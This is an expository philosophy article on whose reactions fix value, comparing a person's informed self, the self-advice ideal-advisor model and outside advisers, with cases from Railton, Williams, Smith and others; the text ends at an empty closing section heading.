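# Whose reactions fix what is valuable: one's own informed self or an outside adviser

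## What does it mean for a judge's reactions to make something valuable?

According to dispositional theories of value in moral philosophy, to be valuable is to be something that a certain judge would react to favourably in certain conditions. The main rival, robust realism, treats value more like shape or size, which an object has whether or not anyone would respond to it. Philosophers who accept the dispositional idea disagree about who the judge is. Some choose the person whose life is in question, but with better information and clearer thinking, while others choose someone else.

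Suppose a hospital in Toronto has offered a job to Inês, a nurse in Lisbon. The pay is better, and she would learn a speciality that her current hospital lacks. But her father is ill, and she has never lived through a northern winter. She wants to know what would be best for her.

Inês could put the question to herself as she is tonight, tired and rather flattered by the offer. She could also put it to her *informed self*, the person she would be with full information and no errors of reasoning. Full information means knowing every relevant fact, usually including what each option would be like to live through. She could ask her informed self what it would want to do in its own position, or what it would want her to do in hers. The answers can differ. The informed self already knows everything a trial month in Toronto could teach, so it has no use for one itself, but it may well want Inês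 to take one. Finally, she could ask an *outside adviser*, an informed judge who is a different person, such as a counsellor who has followed the careers of many nurses who emigrated.

That gives four candidate judges, and nothing guarantees that they agree.

### The schema and Lewis's five questions

All four fit a single pattern:

**X is valuable if and only if judge J would have reaction R to X in conditions C.**

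In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, David Lewis (1999) starts from the rough claim that "values are what we are disposed to value" and asks five questions about it. What attitude is valuing? What category of thing can be a value? Which conditions are ideal? Who are "we"? Is the equivalence necessarily true, or does it merely happen to be true?

Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. Daniel Nolan sets out this view in *What Would Lewis Do?* (2021), a study of how Lewis's scattered remarks on ethics fit together. Inês may crave familiar streets but wish she craved adventure. On Lewis's account, she desires the streets and values the adventure. This lets him discount cravings that a person would gladly be rid of, but a drawback is that what someone wants to want need not move her to act.

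The question about category matters because, as Nolan explains, Lewis treats every desire as a desire to have some property oneself. The property can be personal, such as being courageous, or very broad, such as living in a world where courage is common. The natural candidates for value are then properties of this kind, so we assess the Toronto job as a way Inês might live.

Lewis requires the judge to have the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. Inês can know the average January temperature in Toronto without having any vivid idea of walking to a night shift in it, and Lewis requires the vivid idea. This differs from requiring full information, since somebody could imagine one option thoroughly and still not know many facts about the others. Philosophers call any such specified improvement to a judge an *idealisation*. It matters a great deal whether the idealisation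 can be stated without evaluative words. "Has good taste" already contains the notion of good that the schema was supposed to define, whereas "imagines it vividly" is a description a psychologist could use. King, in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, draws the corresponding distinction between descriptive and normative versions of the ideal judge. Lewis wants a descriptive version, while King thinks the normative versions have the advantage, though they have problems of their own.

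Lewis's "we" can refer to a larger or smaller group, and at the extreme it may refer only to the speaker. The equivalence is a definition, true because of what "value" means. One might worry that this makes value depend on human psychology, so that cruelty would have been a value if people had been disposed to value it. Lewis denies that his theory quite implies this, but admits that "it comes too close for comfort."

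He calls the resulting theory naturalistic, because it reduces facts about value to facts about psychology, and subjective, because the psychology is ours. Inês can still be wrong about what is valuable. She may sincerely believe that emigrating is a fine thing even though full imaginative acquaintance with it would leave her with no wish to want it. The theory explains her mistake using only her dispositions and the options in front of her.

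### Making valuable and finding valuable

The schema leaves out whether the judge's reactions make things valuable. Its "if and only if" runs in both directions, so a judge who always recognized value correctly would satisfy it even if the judge's reactions had nothing to do with why things were valuable.

A judge's reaction *constitutes* value if it makes the thing valuable, and *tracks* value if it only detects value the thing already has. The jury's votes in a song contest constitute winning, because they make one song the winner. Once the jury has voted under the rules, there is no further fact about which song won that it could have missed. A camera at the finishing line of a horse race only tracks winning, because the same horse would have won if the camera had recorded nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* gives an even plainer example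 of tracking: a tennis ball looks spherical because it is roughly a sphere.

A dispositional theorist in the full sense takes the schema to say what makes something valuable. Moving to Toronto is good for Inês *because* the right judge would favour it. This can be true even though no fully informed Inês exists or ever will, just as a vase can be fragile and never break. The value also depends partly on things outside her mind. Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions*, a paper on dispositions in general, describes a disc and an observer so disposed that, if they came together, the disc would cause in him a sensation of yellow. We can describe this as the disc's disposition to affect the observer or as the observer's disposition to respond to the disc. Similarly, a job would win over a nurse because of both its features and her temperament.

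If a judge's reactions track value, it is easy to explain why the judge should be idealised, since an informed judge detects value more reliably. If the reactions constitute value, it is less obvious why the judge needs improving at all, a challenge David Enoch has pressed. Fitting-attitude theory belongs on neither side of this contrast. On this theory, a thing is valuable if a favourable attitude towards it would be merited, and what anyone would in fact feel does not settle whether the attitude is merited.

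### What Smith hoped to gain

The best-known reason for wanting value to depend on reactions is about motivation. Michael Smith gives it in the paper that opens *Dispositional Theories of Value*, the 1989 symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston.

Smith begins with three propositions, each plausible alone. Moral judgements express beliefs. Anyone who judges that it is right for her to do something necessarily has some motive to do it, though perhaps not a decisive one. And motives consist partly of desires. Together, these propositions imply a necessary tie between a belief and a desire, but there seems to be none, because a person can believe anything about the world and still not care. Smith calls this the moral problem. Emotivists such as A. J. Ayer avoid it by denying that moral judgements are beliefs. Philippa Foot and Peter Railton deny the necessary link with motives, and John McDowell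 denies that motives need desires.

A dispositional theorist hopes to keep all three propositions. If judging an act right is believing that one would desire to do it in suitable conditions, then the judgement is true or false like any other belief, but it is also about the judge's own desires. It would not be very surprising if such a belief motivated the judge.

Smith appeals to deliberation to argue that judging an act desirable is connected with being motivated to do it. Suppose Inês thinks all evening, concludes that going is the desirable course, and then says, "Desirable, yes, but so what?" If that were coherent, deliberating could never get anyone to act. Adding a separate desire to do whatever is desirable does not help, because we would have to ask how that desire is connected with deliberation. The obvious answer is that she judges it desirable to do what is desirable, but then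 we would have to ask how that judgment motivates her. Smith allows that exhaustion, despair or apathy can break the link between judgment and motive, so he claims that somebody who judges an act desirable either has a motive to do it or is, to that extent, irrational.

Foot raises a serious objection. Etiquette requires a third-person reply to a third-person letter, but a man can know this rule, not care about it, and still be rational. Foot asks why morality should be different.

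Smith replies with an example borrowed from Foot, the people of Leningrad under siege. They loved their city because they had grown up in it, and they could admit this without thinking that Berliners were mistaken to love Berlin. People who care about justice, by contrast, disapprove of those who are indifferent to it. According to Smith, to disapprove of someone is to think that he has got something wrong, whereas we can dislike someone without thinking so. If indifference to justice were only a product of upbringing, disapproving of it would make no more sense than disapproving of a Berliner's love of Berlin. Smith concludes that we conceive of moral requirements as requirements of reason. From this he derives his formula that an act is right if and only if the agent would desire to do it if he deliberated in accordance with principles of reason that lead from facts about his circumstances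 to conclusions about what is desirable. One such principle might be that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, relieving it is to that extent desirable.

Smith points out that this establishes less than it may seem to, because it reconciles only concepts. If no principles of that kind are valid, every judgement that something is right is strictly speaking false, unless we revise what we mean by "right". The argument also depends heavily on the thought that disapproval implies a mistake, and Simon Blackburn, whom Smith quotes, sees no reason why nasty people must be reasoning badly. Lewis thought that counting the disposition to value the right things as part of "rationality" was only a juggling of terms. He also links value to motivation more loosely than Smith does. His theory guarantees that a person will pursue what is valuable only when her desires match what she would want to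 desire under ideal acquaintance.

### Three things to define

Smith's formula is about right action, while Lewis's is about value in general, and Smith says that the two are not in competition. The word "valuable" in the schema can stand for several things that people often don't distinguish. One is Inês's *personal good*, which is what makes her life go well for her. Another is what she has reason to do, which includes more than her own good, since her father's need for company is also a reason. A third is what it would be morally right for her to do. If she has promised her ward to stay until spring, the promise bears on what is right even if leaving now would be much better for her.

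A judge whose reactions show what a person has reason to do may be the wrong judge of her personal good. Suppose the informed Inês would want to stay in Lisbon for her father's sake, even though she would give up a lot by staying. That preference is a sensible guide to what she has reason to do, but a bad measure of her personal good. A theorist of personal good has to restrict which reactions count, for example to what the judge would want for Inês's own sake.

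When the question is what is morally right, the difficulty is the judge's partiality. Smith contrasts a moral dispute with a disagreement over whether Turner or Pollock is the better painter. We may be content to say that each critic reports how the pictures stand relative to his own sensibility. In a moral dispute, however, we assume that at least one party is mistaken, and we look for reasons that would convince any rational creature. A judge defined by one person's tastes seems unfit to settle such a dispute. But an impartial judge might prefer that the Toronto post go to a needier applicant, and that preference doesn't help someone who is wondering whether she would be happy there.

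An account of value doesn't by itself give us an account of rightness, either. Lewis rejected the view that the right action is whichever produces the best outcome, calling it "all wrong as everyday ethics". Nolan points out that Lewis can explain why a person whose desires are in order would pursue what is valuable, but that he has a harder time explaining why she would respect a duty that stood in the way. On Nolan's reading of two letters from 1991, the most likely solution is that each person has moral values of her own to pursue, such as being a loyal friend herself, as distinct from promoting loyalty in general.

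### Whose psychology, and whose situation?

When Inês asks a friend "what would you do?", he may answer "I'd go." This could mean that he wants her to go, or equally that he would enjoy Toronto himself, since he likes snow and has no sick father. Lewis's treatment of desire makes the ambiguity easy to see. If Inês and her friend each want to live near their own father, in one sense they want the same thing, but each wish is about that person's own life.

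So for any judge, we need to settle both whose psychology supplies the reaction and whose situation the reaction is about. Smith (2009) separates these in a later formula. When a woman judges something desirable in certain circumstances, she believes that she would want it to be so *in those circumstances* if she were fully rational. Her rational self has the desire, but the desire is about circumstances in which she may be confused, frightened or badly informed.

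The four judges of Inês's choice then line up as follows.

| Judge | Whose psychology supplies the reaction? | Whose situation is the reaction about? |
|---|---|---|
| Inês as she is | Her own, unimproved | Her own |
| Her informed self, acting for itself | Her own, improved | The informed self's |
| Her informed self, advising her | Her own, improved | That of Inês as she is |
| An outside adviser | Another person's, informed | That of Inês as she is |

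On the *example model*, Inês should do what her informed self would want to do in its own position. On the *self-advice model*, she should do what her informed self would want the actual Inês to do. Both models use the informed self's psychology but apply it to different situations. An outside adviser also considers the actual Inês's situation, but with a different person's psychology. This difference is easy to miss because most of the literature calls the self-advice model "ideal advisor theory", which suggests a wise counsellor with professional knowledge. The "advisor" is Inês herself, improved, so an argument that she should heed her "ideal advisor" is not an argument for deferring to an expert. The ideal advisor is also different from the *ideal observer* that Roderick Firth described in 1952, an outside judge who is defined by general traits such as knowledge and impartiality and is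 the same for everyone.

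## Why start with the person's own informed reactions?

Inês is the one who would have to live in Toronto, so it is natural to let her wants decide whether moving there would be good for her. But people often want things that turn out badly for them and have no interest in things they would love. The best-known response is to keep the person as judge but consider what she would want if she were better informed.

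### How desires mislead

A man wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle that he doesn't know contains petrol. Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1981), asks whether he has a reason to drink it. If he did drink it, his desire for gin and his belief that this was gin would explain why, and given that false belief he would be acting rationally. Still, it is very odd to say that he has a reason to drink petrol, and more natural to say that he only thinks he has one. The bottle won't satisfy his desire for gin, and he wants its contents only because he is mistaken about what they are. Williams concludes that a desire gives someone no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if he is wrong to think that the act would help to satisfy it.

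The man with the petrol fails to get what he wanted, but people can also get exactly what they wanted and be no better off. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage is doomed. Conversely, Sobel supposes that he would love the taste of pineapple if he tried it, but now has no desire to. It would be strange to infer that eating pineapple could not benefit him.

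So people can want things that would be bad for them and not want things that would be good for them. In each of these cases the person lacks some knowledge, either of a plain fact or of what an experience would be like, that would presumably correct the desire. But the cases don't prove that informed desires are the right standard. A hedonist, who thinks that a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, has a shorter explanation, which is that the marriage would be miserable and the pineapple delicious. We therefore need a further reason to keep desire in the account.

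Loeb (1995), a critic of full-information theories, finds two intuitions behind them. One is that a person's good is tied to what motivates her. The other, which he calls the epistemic intuition, is that her motivations are better when she knows the facts. The petrol and pineapple examples support only the epistemic intuition, so the tie to motivation needs a separate defence.

### From Sidgwick to Railton

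Philosophers have been working on the informed-self answer for well over a century. The pseudonymous LessWrong forum contributor crazy88 and a co-author compare four versions of it.

Henry Sidgwick suggested in 1874 that a man's future good is "what he would now desire" if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him. The word "now" makes the person's present desires the standard. If Inês could foresee each of her possible futures, her good would depend on which she desired today, even if she would feel differently in twenty years.

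John Rawls proposed in 1971 that a person's good is the whole plan she would settle on after "careful reflection", knowing every relevant fact and having considered "what it would be like to carry out these plans". Considering whole plans helps because desires that look fine one at a time may not fit into one life. A well-informed Inês might want both to look after her father and to learn the speciality in Toronto, but she would have to choose between them to settle on a plan.

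In 1982 John Harsanyi added a condition on mood. The preferences that count for him are those a person would have if she had all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were "in a state of mind most conducive to rational choice". Inês could know everything about Toronto and still choose badly tonight because she is tired and flattered. But we can't say which states of mind are conducive to rational choice until we know what rational choice is, so Harsanyi's formula may not give Lewis the purely descriptive idealisation he wanted.

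In "Facts and Values" (1986), Peter Railton argues that a person's good consists in "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information, no cognitive error and no lapse in fitting means to ends. The doubled "want" is new. Railton asks what the informed self would want for the actual person, because the informed self's own needs may be quite different. This makes his theory a self-advice model. Richard Brandt's 1979 theory of rational desire belongs to the same family.

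Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows why theorists tend to keep adding conditions on the judge. I may want a strong drug because I don't know its long-term effects, so I need information. I also need greater powers of mind to understand that information. To choose between two films, I need to know how each would affect me, which I can perhaps learn only by watching them. The theorist therefore ends up with a judge who has experienced every life open to the person. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that someone so changed would still speak for the person she started as.

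### Lonnie and his glass of milk

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, illustrates his version with the case of Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country. Lonnie wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He is homesick and dehydrated, and dehydration is often hard to notice in oneself. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen the dehydration.

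Railton imagines a judge, Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of his body, psychology, history, surroundings and the relevant laws of nature. Lonnie-Plus sees that drinking plenty of clear fluids would soon make Lonnie well and even help with his homesickness. He also sees how distasteful Lonnie would find them, and what would happen if the dehydration continued.

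We then ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want himself to want if he were to step into Lonnie's place, with Lonnie's stomach and tastes, not what he would like to drink himself. He might well want to want clear liquids rather than milk, or at least to act as if he did. If so, clear liquids are good for Lonnie, even though he still craves milk.

Railton adds another traveller, Tad, who is in the same condition as Lonnie but wants clear liquids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Both men acted on their wants, so to explain the difference we have to mention how well those wants matched their interests. Tad may just have been lucky, but if he knew he was dehydrated and what to do about it, we would say he knew what was good for him.

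Railton denies that Lonnie-Plus's preference makes the liquids good. Lonnie has an interest in clear liquids because of facts about his constitution and circumstances, including his existing tastes, his ability to acquire new ones and the effects of the available drinks. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to a physicist who knows everything relevant about a sample of uranium and judges that a certain rate of decay has a probability of one fifth. The physicist's judgement doesn't explain why the probability is one fifth. Lonnie-Plus is therefore closer to the camera at the finishing line than to the song-contest jury, although many of the facts he detects are about Lonnie's own psychology.

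Railton points out that we can be fairly confident about how a small change in belief would affect what someone wants. If Lonnie merely learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change in belief can be broken into many small ones, so we might work out step by step what Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything, would want. Philosophers call this kind of inference *extrapolation*. It works only if the order in which Lonnie learns things doesn't affect what he ends up wanting, which Railton admits is a big "if".

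Lonnie's case shows that his good can differ from what he wants now, but it gives us no reason to prefer his informed self to an outside adviser. He already wants to feel better and is mistaken only about the means, as with the petrol. A local doctor who knew about dehydration and asked what Lonnie could bear to drink would give him the same advice as Lonnie-Plus. To find such a reason, we would need a case in which information changed his ultimate aims, or in which the doctor's aims for him differed from his own.

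Railton also accepts some unattractive results. Given a certain psychology, cruel or philistine pursuits could be part of a person's good even if he were fully informed. Railton would rather call the cruelty morally bad than insist that it could never benefit anyone. This seems reasonable if we distinguish personal good from rightness, but it won't satisfy a theorist who wants the informed self to correct bad character as well as bad information.

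### The resonance requirement

The main argument for tying a person's good to her own psychology also comes from "Facts and Values". Railton writes that anything intrinsically valuable for a person must be linked to what that person finds "in some degree compelling or attractive", or would find so "if he were rational and aware". A conception of his good that might never engage him in any such way would be "intolerably alienated". This is the *resonance requirement*, which many authors call internalism about a person's good. It applies only to what is good for someone in itself. Clear liquids can be good for Lonnie even if they disgust him, because he drinks them to feel better, which appeals to him a great deal.

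Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, brings out the intuition with the case of Samia, a newspaper writer whose friends claim that being a writer is good for her in itself, now, as she is. Writing gives her no pleasure and leaves her depressed and drained. Some people persist with draining work because they think it important, but Samia sees no value in writing and does it because she has to make a living. Given all this, her friends' claim is very hard to believe.

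If Samia's reactions can defeat the claim that writing is good for her, then a theory that ignores people's reactions will sometimes give the wrong answer. If we list goods that are supposed to benefit everybody, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, some items may leave some people cold. We can't use a neighbour's tastes either, since Samia's neighbour may love writing. Her own informed preferences look much safer. In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Tiberius describes this as a trade-off. The more closely we tie well-being to what people actually want, the harder it is to see why it is worth aiming at, as with a person with anorexia who wants above all to be thin. But as we move it further from their psychology, it gets harder to see why it should be *their* aim. Theories of the informed self seem to avoid this problem because they start with the person's own desires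 and then improve them.

Rosati gives the fullest defence of the requirement in a later article, "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996). One of her arguments is that what is good for a person must suit her in particular, and it seems that a thing cannot suit her if she is incapable of caring about it.

The last step is open to question, because a shady corner can suit a fern even though a fern has no feelings or concerns. The argument therefore needs the further premise that what suits a *person* must do so through her feelings or concerns. Hawkins accepts this requirement but doesn't claim to have a direct argument for it. She thinks people's intuitions fall on two sides of "a seemingly unbridgeable divide".

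### Williams on reasons

Williams defends a parallel view about reasons for action, on which someone has a reason to do something only if he could come to be motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from the motives he already has. These motives include his loyalties, projects, emotional habits and ways of evaluating things, as well as his cravings. Besides finding means to his ends, sound deliberation can also include seeing how to satisfy two desires by taking them in turn, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more to him, or imagining an outcome properly for the first time and finding that he no longer wants it.

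Williams tests the claim on Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and none of his motives would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. His family could still say there is a reason for him to join. Williams calls this an external reason, one that is supposed to hold whatever the person's motives are.

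Williams's argument against external reasons starts from how reasons explain action. If something is a reason to act, someone must be able to act for that reason, and it must then help to explain what he does. But only something that motivates Owen can explain his enlisting, and the supposed reason was there all along without motivating him. Perhaps he could come to *believe* that family honour is a reason to join, and the belief could move him. The defender of external reasons must then say that Owen would reach this belief by reasoning correctly. But if his existing motives supported the conclusion, he would have had an internal reason from the start, and if they didn't, he would have no motive to reason from. Williams infers that statements of external reasons are very probably all false.

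Williams accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a man who needs medicine has no reason, in the internal sense, to take it if he has no interest in his health and neither better information nor sound deliberation would give him one. He adds that we can seldom know all this about anyone, and that when we urge the man to take the medicine, we usually assume that at some level he wants to be well.

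This gives less support to the informed-self theory of personal good than it may seem. What a person has reason to do can differ from what is good for him, so one could agree that the man has no reason to take the medicine and still think it would be good for him. Williams also allows less idealisation than Railton, whose judge knows everything, however remote. For Williams, a fact that someone doesn't know can give him a reason, but it seems that its bearing on what he does must be "fairly close and immediate". Otherwise we should say only that he *would* have a reason if he knew.

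### Who has to feel the appeal, and when?

If a good must appeal to the actual person before she has it, then pineapple isn't good for Sobel, who has no desire for it. This is the problem that led us to idealise. Railton's clause "at least if he were rational and aware" avoids it by allowing the good to appeal to the informed self instead.

But something that appeals only to a person's informed self may also be alien to that person. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving difficult theorems. The informed self's wish to prove another theorem seems to have little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well. On Railton's account, what matters is what the informed self would want the labourer to want. This helps, since the informed self may not want theorems *for the labourer*, but it doesn't guarantee that the labourer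 will care what his informed self wants for him.

Rosati therefore requires both. Under her "two-tier" version, the informed self must care about the thing for the actual person's sake, and the actual person, in an ordinary calm frame of mind, must care about what the informed self would want for her. She may still have no desire for the thing itself. Suppose Inês finds the thought of Toronto dreary, but learns that if she knew everything she would want herself to go. This would probably make her think again. Railton describes the same psychology. When we doubt whether something we want is really good for us, we usually suspect that we know too little or haven't thought clearly, so learning what we would want with full knowledge is directly relevant to the doubt. He grants that the adjustment may be "merely psychological" and that we may not be rationally required to make it. This is a difficulty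 for Rosati, because if someone were too stubborn to care what any improved version of herself wanted, it would seem to follow that nothing could be good for her.

Hawkins asks when a person must respond to a good, rather than who must respond. She distinguishes goods a person already has from goods she could have, and applies the requirement of a positive response only to those she has. If Samia is aware of something that is good for her now, she must respond positively to it or have some continuing positive attitude towards it. If she is unaware of it, it must be true that she would have responded positively had she been aware of it. Pineapple passes this test because Sobel would enjoy it while eating it.

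This gives Hawkins a reply to the objection that people are often alienated from what is good for them. Someone's best choice may involve learning new skills, changing direction or even changing herself, and she may not see it as good. Hawkins can accept this, since what she would gain after the change is still only a possible good. Inês may be unmoved by Toronto today and flourish there in two years. But Hawkins rules out Inês having the good, knowing that she has it, and getting nothing from it.

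But the objection goes further, because some people seem to benefit from things they don't value. In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Fanciullo imagines someone who constantly enjoys eating, dancing, reading and playing but never values any of it. If something is good for a person only when she values it, this life is no better for her than one spent staring at a wall without emotion, which is hard to accept. Infants, cats and dogs raise the same problem. They don't seem capable of valuing anything, yet an infant's health and happiness are surely good for it.

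Fanciullo replies by weakening the requirement. He asks only for some positive feeling in connection with the good, which an infant can have and the dancing reader has plenty of. He contrasts them with Ann, whose job is tedious and meaningless to her, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames her. Nothing connected with any of these attracts her, and a theory that still counted them as good for her would be alienating in the way Railton worried about.

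The weaker requirement is much easier to believe, but it gives much weaker support for making the informed self the judge. Fanciullo intends it as a condition that hedonists, desire theorists and those who favour a list of goods should all accept, so it can't be used to decide between them. It does exclude a judge who ignores how the person herself responds to things, such as a counsellor who recommends Toronto to Inês because he loves snow. But it allows a counsellor who recommends Toronto because he has good evidence that she would come to love living there.

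## Should we copy our informed self or take its advice?

Suppose Inês decides that her own informed self is the right judge. She still has to choose between copying it, as on the example model, and taking its advice, as on the self-advice model. If we write A for the actual person and A+ for the informed self, the two models are:

**Example model: A has reason to do X if and only if A+ would want to do X in A+'s own position.**

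**Self-advice model: A has reason to do X if and only if A+ would want A to do X in A's position.**

Both formulas are about reasons for action because most of the philosophers in this dispute discuss those. A theorist of personal good also has to choose between copying and advice, and Railton chose advice when he asked what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie.

Copying our informed self and taking its advice often lead to the same choice. If a man's glass contains petrol, his informed self would not want to drink from it or want him to. The two models give different answers when a person's ignorance or bad reasoning is part of their problem, since their informed self has neither.

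### The conditional fallacy

Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, complained that many philosophers had been making a mistake that nobody had clearly described. He named it the *conditional fallacy*, which is to define a thing by what would hold under a certain condition when meeting that condition would itself change that thing. He found it mainly in writings on knowledge, but also in Rawls's definition of "good".

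In *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, Suikkanen illustrates the fallacy with Mark Johnston's example of a shy chameleon. Suppose we define a red thing as one that would look red to normal observers in good light. A green chameleon is sitting alone on a leaf, but it blushes red whenever people look at it, so it would look red to them if they came. By our definition, it is already red, even though it is still green.

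A filmgoer who wants to see a particular film tonight but doesn't know the session times has a reason to look them up. Under the example model, her reasons depend on what her fully informed self would want to do in its own position. That self lacks the ignorance that gives her this reason. It already knows the session times, so it has no wish to look them up, and the model implies that she has no reason to look them up either.

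Someone with a reason to reach an end normally has a reason to take the means to it, and looking up the times is a means for her, though not for her informed self. This counts against the reply that her only real reason is to be at the cinema by eight, which her informed self would want too.

The example model has the same problem with most of what we do to make up for our shortcomings. Sušnik (2017), in *Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances*, discusses a man who keeps making logical mistakes and could take a logic course. He surely has a reason to take it, but a version of him who never made such mistakes would have no interest in it.

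The self-advice model handles both cases easily. The filmgoer's informed self knows when the film starts and knows that she doesn't. If it wants her to see the film, it will want her to look up the times. As Suikkanen explains, we can idealise the adviser as much as we like without changing the situation of the person being advised.

He also mentions two more general repairs, but neither would help the example model. Lewis proposed that we hold fixed whatever underlies an object's disposition while we imagine the test. This might work for the chameleon, since we can imagine people looking at it while its skin stays as it is. But the filmgoer's reason depends on her ignorance, and we can't hold that fixed while imagining her fully informed. Crispin Wright proposed that we apply such a definition only where the ideal conditions are actually met. The definition would then cover only the reasons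 of fully informed people, and the filmgoer isn't fully informed.

### The angry squash player

In the filmgoer's case, the example model leaves out a reason she has. The model can also imply that someone has a reason when he seems to have none, as Smith (1995) argues in *Internal Reasons* with a case he adapts from Gary Watson.

A man has just lost a game of squash and is so humiliated that he desperately wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would have no such desire. He would want to show good sportsmanship by walking over and shaking his opponent's hand, so on the example model he has reason to do this. But he is not calm, and if he gets within reach of his opponent he will hit him.

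On the self-advice model, we ask what his calm and rational self would want *him* to do, given the state he is in. It would want him to smile politely and get away from his opponent as soon as possible, and Smith concludes that this is what he has reason to do. Overton (1996), reviewing Smith's paper, finds the argument straightforward. My better self stays calm in situations that are tense for me, so I may be unable to do what he would do, and it would be foolish to follow his example.

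A defender of the example model can't put the rational self in the player's exact position, temper included, because nobody can be fully rational and also too angry to think straight. Williams made the same point when he replied to John McDowell that if we define someone's circumstances partly by his failings, the ideal person can't be in them.

García Duque (2019), in *The concept of 'rationality' in the practical sphere*, thinks the distinction between the models is artificial. We teach players to shake hands after a defeat, and many do so even when they are furious. If this player can deliberate at all, García Duque sees nothing to stop his rational self from advising him to do the same.

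This is a fair complaint about the example, because it matters whether the player can't control himself or merely won't. If he could shake hands with a little effort, it seems too indulgent to tell him that he has no reason to. Both models then imply that he has a reason to shake hands, but they are still different models, and the filmgoer's case doesn't depend on self-control.

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, has since given an example in which the person can do what his ideal self does, but only painfully. A man wants only to have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. An apple would give him more pleasure in the long run than a chocolate, but the chocolate is in front of him and he wants it more. He can get himself to choose the apple only through painful self-control, such as pinching himself. His ideal self simply eats the apple, so on the example model he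 has most reason to do the same. On the self-advice model, what he has most reason to do depends on how much the pinching would hurt. If the pain would outweigh the extra pleasure from the apple, his ideal self would not want him to go through with it. This seems right, and it is a better argument for self-advice than the squash game because we don't have to decide what the man is incapable of.

Sušnik disagrees with Smith about the squash player for another reason. He thinks the player does have a reason to congratulate his opponent, as long as the player could reach that conclusion by sound deliberation from his present motives. In his view, the player's anger is an obstacle to acting on that reason, and we should remove the obstacle. This is plausible if we are listing everything that counts in favour of the handshake. It is less helpful to the player, who has to act within seconds and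 can't get rid of his anger by then.

### Can advice move anyone?

In *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, Johnson (1997) defends the example model. He argues that it can easily accommodate Smith's cases, and that Smith is proposing an unambitious conception of practical rationality rather than a rival model.

We could defend the example model by making the exemplar less perfect. Imagine a squash player who has an equally bad temper but knows what he is like after a defeat, so he leaves the court. The angry player would do well to copy him. Williams similarly says that someone who knows he lacks temperance has good reason to avoid things that a temperate person could safely do. But the filmgoer would need to copy somebody who doesn't know the session times, and that person no longer has full information. So the example model survives only if we give up a good part of the idealisation.

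Johnson also raises a dilemma for the self-advice model. The squash player's rational self wants the player to leave the court, but has no desire to leave it himself, since he is not on it. The player wants to stay and hit someone. So the player can have a reason to leave even though no version of him desires to leave. If Smith ties reasons only to advice, he loses the link between reasons and motivation. If he restores the link by adding that the player would want to leave if he were rational, he returns to the example model.

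This is especially awkward for Smith, who wanted value to depend on a judge's reactions largely because this seemed likely to explain how judgements about what to do can motivate people.

Sobel objects, in a passage quoted by Ariela Tubert, that on the self-advice model a consideration can give A a reason without being able to explain anything A or A+ does. He imagines a distinctive taste that people are glad to have tried once but don't want to try again. Someone who knows the taste would recommend it to a version of himself who didn't. But people learn what the taste is like only by trying it, and then they no longer want to. So it seems the taste itself could never move anyone to try it.

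In a later, more extreme example of Johnson's, which Sušnik retells, a man wakes up believing that he is James Bond. His informed self would want him to see a doctor. But the informed self has no delusion and so doesn't need a doctor, while the man himself thinks he is well. He may still go to hospital, perhaps because he believes an enemy agent is hiding there, but not for the reason his informed self had in mind.

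We cannot get the motivation back by asking what the person would do if she actually met her adviser, because the meeting itself could change her. Hyun, in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, describes a Mrs Prideful who would lose all her ordinary motivations, even the desire to eat when hungry, if she realised that she was dealing with somebody far more rational than herself. It would be absurd to conclude that she now has no reason to eat, so a test of this kind commits the conditional fallacy again.

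Tubert (2016) gives the fullest reply to Johnson and Sobel in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*. She argues that the motive need not belong to the adviser, because the person being advised already has it. Suppose I want to get to the beach quickly but don't know that the number 5 bus is the fastest way. I have no desire to take the number 5, but my desire to get to the beach could move me to take it, and that is enough for the reason to be able to explain what I do. More exactly, a consideration gives A a reason to do something only if there is a possible situation in which A does it *because of* that consideration, while A's circumstances, including A's basic desires and abilities, stay the same. Tubert doubts that Sobel's example of a taste is a counterexample, since a trusted friend could persuade me that it was worth trying.

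Even if A's own motives determine what the adviser would recommend, Tubert argues that we can't replace the adviser by asking, as Williams did, what A would conclude by deliberating soundly. Sometimes a person's problem is precisely that he can't deliberate soundly. A sound deliberator can't be in that state, so we can't sensibly ask what he would do in it, but we can ask what he would advise someone who is.

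In *Advisors and Deliberation* (2011), Steven Arkonovich defends accounts based on the person's own deliberation against the charge that they commit the conditional fallacy. He argues that ideal-advisor accounts are prone to a closely related error. He thinks they can avoid it only by accepting the main idea behind the deliberative accounts, which would make them neither very different from those accounts nor much better.

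Idealisation might distort advice as well as conduct. Suppose the filmgoer's informed self knows the plot of every film and has become bored with cinema. It may no longer care whether she sees this one, and then it won't want her to look up the times. The natural remedy is to require it to base its advice on *her* interest in films. But this makes her present motives the starting point, as they were for Williams. Tubert would probably not object, since she offers her account as a version of his.

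### Reasons that a person can't recognise

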